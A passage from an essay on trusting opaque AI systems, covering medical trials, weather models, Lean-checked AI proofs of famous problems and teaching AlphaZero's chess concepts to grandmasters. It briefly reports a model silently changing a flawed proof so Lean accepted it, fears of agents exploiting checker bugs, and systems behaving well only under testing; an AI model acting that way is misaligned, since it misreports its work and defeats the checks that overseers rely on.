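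Modest reliability is therefore easy to demonstrate, but extreme reliability requires a very large number of good results. If the woman with diabetes injects insulin three times a day, a year without a dangerous dose is a record of about 1,100 doses. That only shows that the rate of dangerous doses is probably below 1 in 365, which would still allow one every four months. She would need 27 such years to show that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 patients could collect the same number of doses, about 30,000, in ten days, but they would be equally good evidence only under assumptions that are easy to violate.

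Relying on a record of good results assumes that conditions stay the same. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. After it had succeeded in the United States, hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, and only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local clinicians thought best. The clinicians could have been wrong, but the American record could not show that they were. A change in the patients, equipment or software can make an old record less relevant. A record can also become less relevant when testing ends, if the system behaves well only while people are testing it.

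The cases also have to be independent. If the system fails because of something about a particular patient, thirty doses given to that patient are not thirty separate tests. In the extreme case, where all of a patient's doses are safe or none are, the ten-day trial has only 1,000 independent cases, and its bound is 3 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If the system gives dangerous doses to people with kidney failure and the trial enrolled none, running the trial for another year wouldn't reveal the problem. Installing the same network in a hundred hospitals also doesn't give a hundred independent tests of a flaw that every copy shares.

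Finally, people have to notice the failures. If they notice only half, the chance that a use appears clean is 1 − *p*/2, so the bound doubles to 6/*n* and they need 60,000 apparently clean uses instead of 30,000. More generally, if they notice a share *d* of failures, the bound is 3/(*dn*). If they notice none, they can't learn the failure rate from any number of uses. A low blood sugar reading is hard to miss, but if everyone overlooks a tumour on a mammogram, nobody can tell that day that anything went wrong.

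### Weather forecasts and breast screening

Weather forecasting comes unusually close to meeting these assumptions. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running a machine-learned model called AIFS operationally alongside its conventional model, which computes the weather from the laws of physics. AIFS learned from decades of past weather, and nobody can tell from its parameters why it predicts rain on a particular day, but anyone can check the prediction when that day arrives. ECMWF reported at the launch that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, by up to 20%.

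Forecasters can score both models every day at thousands of places, so they can see failures within days and notice straight away if an update makes things worse. The scores are less independent than their number suggests, because one misjudged high-pressure system can spoil a week of forecasts across half of Europe. Conditions also change. A good average over ordinary days is weak evidence of how a model will handle a storm stronger than any in its training data, which is when people most need a warning. This is a reason to keep the physics-based model running. At its launch, AIFS also took its starting picture of the atmosphere from the conventional system, so its record was partly a record of the two together.

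In breast screening, feedback takes years, and the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was designed to allow for that delay. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial used version 1.7 of the commercial system Transpara, which scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

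The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. They did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

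Other results were more clearly favourable. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Higher detection isn't always good, because screening can find cancers that would never have harmed anyone. The expert panel behind that paper thinks this did not happen here, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers are still the better test, because these failures come to light whether or not anyone looks for them.

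The trial could produce this evidence without anyone knowing why Transpara gave a particular mammogram a 10. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so MASAI compared two ways of organising radiologists' work. It didn't test letting the system clear low-scoring women by itself. It also couldn't show whether radiologists who work this way for decades would stay as good at reading mammograms.

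The software has also changed since. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past examinations. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, it did so in 44.5% of cases, almost the same as the old version's 45.0%. The new version looks at least as good, and it would be unreasonable to repeat a trial of 100,000 women after every update. But scores on old images can't show how many cancers radiologists would miss if they worked with the new version, so a clinic that updates is partly guessing that MASAI's result still applies.

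### The pneumonia model

In MASAI, the researchers tested the system in the job that clinics would use it for. A system tested only on past records can do extremely well and still be dangerous. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient, had 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.)

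The researchers were also trying a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the method learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project said the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

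Testing the model on past data could not reveal the problem because the rule made correct predictions. Researchers test a model on records that they held back from training, and in those records, too, asthmatics had received intensive care and survived. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse because, as Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a model gains accuracy on the test set by predicting patterns like this one.

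The hospitals needed to know how likely a patient was to die if they sent her home, but the records showed how likely patients were to die given the care that hospitals normally provided. Ten times as many records would have made the network's estimates of risk under normal care more precise, but would not have shown the risk of sending patients home. Using the network would also have broken the assumption of constant conditions, because hospitals that followed its advice would have withdrawn the intensive care that made asthmatics look safe.

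London thinks this case supports his view. The network accurately predicted deaths under standard care, which is useful for some purposes, and Caruana agrees that such a model would suit a health insurer. London argues that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had validated it for. That is fair, but people have to realise that predicting deaths under standard care is different from making that decision, and in this project they realised it because they could read a rule.

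The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, even though they knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthmatics. They worried about similar problems they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care, and the network had learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could simply change the weight.

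Caruana and colleagues later showed that they did not have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Their model adds together a separate curve for each feature of the patient and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can see how it treats asthma and redraw that curve. On data from 14,199 patients it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers suspect is again due to earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors could spot these problems because the model had only 46 inputs with familiar names and they knew enough medicine to be suspicious. An equivalent error spread over thousands of pixels would be much harder to see.

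A randomised trial might have caught the asthma error, because it would have measured what happens when hospitals follow the network's advice. If they had sent asthmatics home, more of them would have died. But the trial's overall result might not have shown it. In a trial with 5,000 patients in each group, including 250 with asthma, using the network might double deaths among the asthmatics from 12 to 24. About 11% of the patients in Caruana's data died, so we would expect around 540 deaths per group, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 20. Slightly better decisions about the other patients could easily offset the 12 extra deaths. The researchers would have to compare the asthmatics separately, which they would do only if they had thought of asthma.

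The doctors in the trial might also have ignored the network and admitted asthmatics anyway. The trial would then have shown, correctly, that doctors who use the network do well, and patients would have started dying only when some hospital stopped letting doctors overrule it. If the trial had exposed the error, it would have been because patients died, and the readable rule let the researchers prevent those deaths. So a trial is much better evidence than accuracy on old records, but it does not replace looking inside a system when people can.

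### Whether the doctor knows

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who relies on a system that has passed a good trial may still not know that its output is true. In their example, a doctor uses a reliable but opaque system to predict the risk that a patient's breast cancer will recur. AI systems can malfunction, the doctor has no way to check the output, and the stakes are high. They conclude that if the doctor forms a true belief, he does so by luck, which is incompatible with knowledge.

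They support this with a version of the safety condition, on which a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. For example, someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be justified in believing that it lost, and she is almost certainly right. But many people would say that she doesn't know it lost until she sees the result, since very little would have had to go differently for it to win. Schmidt and colleagues hold that the doctor's belief could easily have been false in this way, relative to his own perspective, despite his evidence that the system is reliable. However, safety may not fully explain luck. Ochoa (2025) argues in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination* that some lottery cases fall outside any reasonable version of the condition.

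A reliabilist could deny that the doctor's belief is unsafe. On a more external reading, safety depends on how close the system actually came to malfunctioning. If it malfunctions only under unusual circumstances and nothing was unusual, his belief could not easily have been false, even if he couldn't tell. Schmidt and colleagues get a different answer because they judge safety from the doctor's perspective, but reliabilists deny that a believer needs to be able to tell that a process is working.

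Their argument may also rule out too much. Doctors can't usually check a blood test either, and laboratory equipment malfunctions. If a doctor can know a patient's potassium level from a laboratory report, it is not obvious why he couldn't know her risk of recurrence from a well-tested system. Laboratory mistakes are easier to catch, though. A laboratory can test a fresh sample on another machine, and technicians know how their equipment tends to fail. Running the same network again on the same data will often just return the same answer.

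The best reply is probably to drop the claim that the doctor knows and keep the claim that his belief is justified. *Grounds for trust* argues that opaque simulations can give us knowledge, but Durán's definition of justification in *Beyond transparency* requires only that a belief come from a reliable algorithm. As the lottery example shows, a person can be justified in believing something without knowing it. The question is then whether the doctor may act on a belief that is justified but isn't knowledge.

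He often has to. Suppose that trials have shown that the system misjudges 5% of patients like his, and that oncologists without it misjudge 10%. If he can't know that the system is right about this patient, he can't know that his own less accurate judgement is right, either. Refusing to act doesn't avoid the problem, because withholding chemotherapy is also a decision based on an uncertain prediction. A rule that he must never act without knowledge would leave him with nothing to do, while the error rates at least give him a reason to prefer the system. (They don't settle whether the patient would accept months of harsh treatment for a small reduction in risk, which is for her to decide.)

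A doctor's lack of knowledge matters more when he could find out more. It would be foolish to throw away a lottery ticket without checking the result, even though it almost certainly lost, because checking is easy and the mistake could cost a fortune. Similarly, a doctor who is about to rule out chemotherapy because of one opaque score has a good reason to order another test if a suitable one exists, and the reason is stronger when the stakes are higher. If there isn't one, he should usually go with whichever method has the better record on patients like his.

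## Checking an answer nobody can follow

The doctor relies on the system's record because he cannot check its prediction about one patient. People can check some other outputs individually, and then the source's record hardly matters. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the multiplication in an hour without knowing how he found them.

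The P versus NP problem, which Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* lists among the major open problems of computational mathematics, is roughly the question of whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, an AI system could solve a hard problem in a way that nobody understands, and people could still check the solution easily. But some claims have no evidence that is easy to check. If a chess engine reported that White can force a win from the opening position, the evidence would have to cover every reply Black could make.

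Theorems are often easier to check than to discover, because a complete proof can establish a claim about infinitely many cases in finitely many steps.

### How a proof assistant works

A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians usually leave for readers to fill in. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

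Suppose we want to prove that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. By definition, *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Then *n* + 2 = 2*k* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1), which is also twice a whole number. In a formal proof, each step must follow from a definition, an axiom or a theorem already proved formally. Even the rule that lets us factor out the 2 needs a proof.

A proof assistant is a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them. Microsoft developed the best-known one, Lean, in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended. A small section of Lean's code, called the kernel, checks the proofs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The rest of Lean, which is much larger, fills in routine steps, searches for useful theorems and draws on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics. Users don't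 need to trust the rest, because the kernel receives the finished proof with every step spelled out and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

They don't need to trust the author of the proof, either. An AI system's proof has to pass the same check as a professor's, even if the system was built to deceive people. They do need to trust the kernel, but that is much easier than trusting a neural network, because the kernel is short and experts can understand what each part does.

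### Proofs that nobody can survey

Before proof assistants became common, mathematicians were already arguing about proofs too long to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand configurations and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning that someone could go through all of it and see that it was correct. Nobody could do that with this proof, so he concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof and allowing a kind of experiment, a computer run, into mathematics.

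Relying on a computer to check a proof is partly empirical, but so is relying on a referee's attention, so this seems a weak objection about certainty. Human readers also make mistakes. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, his audience applauded, but a reviewer later found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand their own part, while nobody understands the whole. For the four-colour theorem, Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof in 2005, so mathematicians no longer have to trust a program written for that one problem.

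Tymoczko's objection is stronger if we take it to be about understanding. A reader learns that the colouring works out in case after case, but not much about why four colours are enough. Haken seems to have seen this. According to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he told a congress in 1978 that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, and asked who wanted to see it. But people had devised the strategy and could explain it to each other, and the computer only did the tedious part.

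### The Navier-Stokes result

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an idealised fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, called a blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

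On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved that a blow-up can happen. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest until a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), this settles two of the Clay Institute's four versions of the problem, the two that amount to disproving smoothness. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours to find the proof, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on a formal version. OpenAI published a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean. Two mathematicians working on related problems have questioned whether OpenAI drew on their work, which OpenAI denies.

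Few mathematicians think the result is wrong, because the Lean code compiles, meaning Lean accepts it without errors. But those interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* had learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. Writing soon after the announcement, Gamburd knew of nobody who had publicly claimed to have read the whole thing.

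The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under its rules, a solution must have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and be generally accepted, so the institute could not recognise this one before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. As of early December 2026, mathematicians broadly accept the theorem but do not yet fully understand the paper. The version without an outside force is less settled. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up in that version too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that the pair had not yet released a numerical data file needed for a key step, so others could not fully check the proof.

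### Whether the code matches the paper

Correct Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper it accompanies is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026).

They begin with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that relies on the factorisation

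*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²

and asserts that both factors are non-negative. This is wrong twice over. The factor *x* − 1 is negative when *x* is below 1, and the factorisation itself is false, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is actually 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and that product really is non-negative from −1 upwards. When they asked the model to write their argument in Lean, it silently used the correct factorisation and returned code that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was fine.

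This can happen because the AI in such systems usually drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the formal proof still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation, so the repeated revisions push the AI towards a different proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the Navier-Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns an equation *N*φ = *F* on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. *F* is a known smooth function, *N* takes a derivative in one fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The lemma limits how sharply φ can vary, given how sharply *F* varies. In the paper, bounding the first *m* derivatives of φ requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the corresponding Lean theorem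 requires *m* + 5.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in method. Both proofs break *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. Solving the equation can magnify a wave by a factor of up to about 1 + |*k*|, so the waves in *F* must shrink quickly as the frequency rises. With four extra derivatives, the magnified waves shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, which is fast enough for their sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose result that makes them shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. This is faster than necessary, and it means the proof has to assume one more derivative of *F* to reach the same kind of conclusion.

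The formal proof still reaches its theorem with this weaker lemma. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's stronger bound cannot cite the Lean code for it and would have to check the paper's own calculation. For an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a substantially different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's paper is correct. Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier-Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That may well be true, but it would mean that Lean has checked only one proof and that people still have to referee the other, which is the one they can read.

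The study also makes the more ambitious claim that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem. A textbook might define a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution, without showing that any such *n* exists. A faithful translator would have to notice if none exists, and no program can determine that in every case. Lean won't necessarily report an error, because its function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. But the result only rules out a translator that never fails on any possible text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, though they found it delicate and very time-consuming.

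### What people still have to read or trust

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Nobody had read all the code, but people still had to do three things that Lean's kernel could not.

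The kernel checks that the code proves the formal statement, but a person has to read that statement and confirm that it means what it should. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Reading a short statement and the definitions it depends on is far less work than reading 17 million lines, but people cannot skip it. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations. A critic quoted by Bastounis and colleagues looked through one of the books and could not find a single target statement without a fatal error.

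People also have to trust the kernel that checks the proof, and it can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and similar programs spiked briefly in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that would be easier than proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

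Breitner went further and wrote a checker with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks he ran on Alpöge's code. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code did not assume the conclusion as an extra axiom. A sceptic can still doubt set theory or the hardware, but the first doubt applies to most of modern mathematics and the second to everything people do with computers.

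Finally, anyone who relies on a written proof has to trust that it matches the formal one, or check this separately. Alpöge avoided this problem by having no written proof, as Torres points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). He also has little to offer people who want to learn from the result. In Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. He had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke. In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he wrote that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

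### When results arrive faster than people can check them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age (2026) that OpenAI soon retracted three because of an elementary error and amended several others whose results did not hold up. A senior colleague of hers tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

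About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Buzzard. The three retracted papers had none, and their error was a wrong sign, the kind of mistake a kernel catches. But a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that in around 38 of 290 cases, or roughly one in eight, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In mid-November, he wrote that in many cases nobody had yet systematically run the tests that would show whether the main result was proved.

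The other 55%, about 400 papers, need human referees. If each takes an expert a month, that is 33 years of work, and perhaps only a handful of people are qualified to read any given paper. Formalising everything would shift much of this work to machines. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), but they fear that a rushed effort would do lasting damage. One mistranslated definition in a shared library could undermine every later proof that relies on it.

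On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof, which five physicists were to assess first. For two weeks, everyone else had to take OpenAI's word for the result, which formal checking is supposed to make unnecessary.

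On 10 November the physicists declared themselves satisfied. As Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports, they had checked that the Lean version states the right problem, and they published its roughly one million lines. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which remained unpublished, and no reason was given for withholding it. Once the code was public, this secrecy mattered much less for deciding whether the theorem is true, because anyone could read the formal statement and rerun the check. But it still kept other mathematicians from learning how the proof works.

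### Devices that engineers can measure but not explain

The Princeton chips come with no proof that they work, but engineers can measure how much power a chip delivers at each frequency. They compare the results with a specification, which plays the same role as the formal statement in a Lean proof. If the specification leaves out heat, a chip can meet it and still fail, just as Lean code can correctly prove the wrong theorem.

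Measurement is weaker than proof in that it covers only the chips and conditions tested. By the rule of three, 300 chips without a fault show only that the fault rate is probably below 1%. An engineer who knows why a conventional layout works can often tell how it will behave between the temperatures she tested, and which small manufacturing errors would matter. If she cannot explain a layout, she has to test more conditions and leave wider safety margins. This costs money but doesn't undermine the approach, since chips are cheap to test in large numbers.

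Nobody can build a kilometre-long gravitational-wave detector just to try out a layout, so the physicists who used Mario Krenn's software had to check its designs by calculation first. They could trust the calculation without understanding why a design did so well, because they know how light behaves when it meets a mirror or passes through a crystal. But the calculation may leave something out, such as a source of noise, and a program that searches for the highest calculated sensitivity may then find a design that looks good only because of the omission. A small experiment, like the Chinese team's test of the entanglement-swapping layout, can reveal such an omission.

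In both cases, engineers and physicists want a device that works, and they can use good enough measurements to check whether they have one. Understanding the layout would help them improve the device or adapt it to another purpose, but it wouldn't make the existing chip transmit any better.

### When the aim is to understand

Mathematicians often want an understanding that no check can give them. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's desire to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

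Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, but wrote them up in a style others found hard to learn from. Within a few years, mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, partly because they thought he would leave little for others to prove. This happened even though his theorems were correct and a person had found them. He concluded that other mathematicians had needed to learn his ways of thinking more than they needed further results.

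In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, made a similar complaint about AI. In a passage that Bastounis and colleagues quote, the medalists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

A check can show that a theorem is true without showing why, so it isn't enough for someone who wants to know why. How much this matters depends on the theorem. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof makes all of them secure even if nobody reads it. Physicists already had good reason to trust the Yang-Mills equations, whose predictions match experiments extremely closely. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a very important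 milestone but told Mint that it is unlikely to change how physicists work. Most of its value would therefore have to come from its ideas, which are in the part that OpenAI has not published. Buckmaster hopes that deeper insight into the Navier-Stokes equations will lead to better models of turbulence, but knowing that a blow-up can happen doesn't by itself improve any model.

Defenders of these results can reply that people can work out an explanation later, as Adhikari's team eventually did for its detector. Gómez-Serrano thinks the Navier-Stokes proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Alpöge suspects that much of his code is unnecessary and that people will be able to greatly simplify the argument. A formal check makes this rewriting more attractive, because it reduces the risk of working for a year on a proof that turns out to be wrong.

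This is a good reply for famous problems, where many people will want to do the work, but it is less convincing as a general policy. Mathematicians later found a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, but it still needed a computer, so a readable proof may take a long time even when people want one. Explaining someone else's theorem also tends to earn less credit than proving a new one, and most of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release are not famous. Gamburd adds that training does not favour readable proofs, because the main reward comes from the proof checker, which accepts unreadable proofs just as easily.

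But companies could reward readability too, or publish fewer results and use more of their computing power to explain them. AI-assisted mathematics doesn't have to be obscure. Before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had made progress on closely related problems with a lot of help from AI, and Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

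## Putting machine concepts and reasoning into human terms

Buckmaster could explain his ideas to Tao by phone because they already shared most of the concepts involved. When an AI system finds something on its own, someone may first have to put it into human terms. Researchers have tried teaching people concepts found inside a network, fitting a simple model to a complicated one, and reading the text a language model writes as it works. Any of these methods can leave people with an understanding that doesn't match what the system does, so they also need a way to check whether it does.

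### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, even though it was never trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

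The researchers first checked whether AlphaZero's games were likely to contain anything that human games lack. They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and counted how many independent dimensions the numbers inside each layer covered for each set. In one late layer, the grandmasters' positions covered 7,857 dimensions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. The two sets were almost equal before the network processed them (730 and 728), which suggests that AlphaZero's games do contain something extra.

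To search for concepts, Schut and colleagues assumed that a list of numbers, *v*, can represent each concept. To score a position for a concept, they multiplied each number in *v* by the matching number inside AlphaZero's network and added the products. If *v* is (0, 2, 0) and the network's numbers for a position are (5, 3, 1), the score is 6. AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a *v* that gives higher scores along the selected line than along the rejected ones, move after move. If the plan works by avoiding something, they looked for lower scores instead. They favoured lists with mostly zeros to leave out irrelevant information. They also used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which made the concepts more likely to be complex ones that the program had learned late in its training.

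This gave them many candidates, which they filtered first for teachability. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. The earlier version trained on some of these positions and was tested on others. A concept passed if this training improved the test results more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. To find concepts that were new to people, the researchers then tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave a closer match. That removed 27.1% of those left, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. The rejected candidates weren't necessarily impossible for people to learn, since the candidates included familiar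 concepts and patterns that applied to a single position.

In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where a black pawn can attack it, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the move that seems wasted lets White later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out better. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

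The grandmasters first tried a set of puzzles like this one, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
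| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. That is a large improvement for players who had little left to learn from anyone else, but the sample is tiny. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If studying had made no difference, and each of the 10 scores that changed was as likely to rise as fall, the chance of at least 8 rising would be about 5%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the results per concept seem to imply a standard error of at least 0.3. They call the study a proof of concept and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

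Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned only to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, not the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players this experienced, who search for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they had the earlier version of the program do.

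Finding AlphaZero's move in an unseen position is a good test of a faithful translation, because a player can't pass it by repeating what he has been told. But he could find the right move for a different reason. It would help to know whether the *v* the researchers found affects AlphaZero's play. In a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested their method on familiar chess concepts and found that amplifying a concept inside the network shifted AlphaZero's play.

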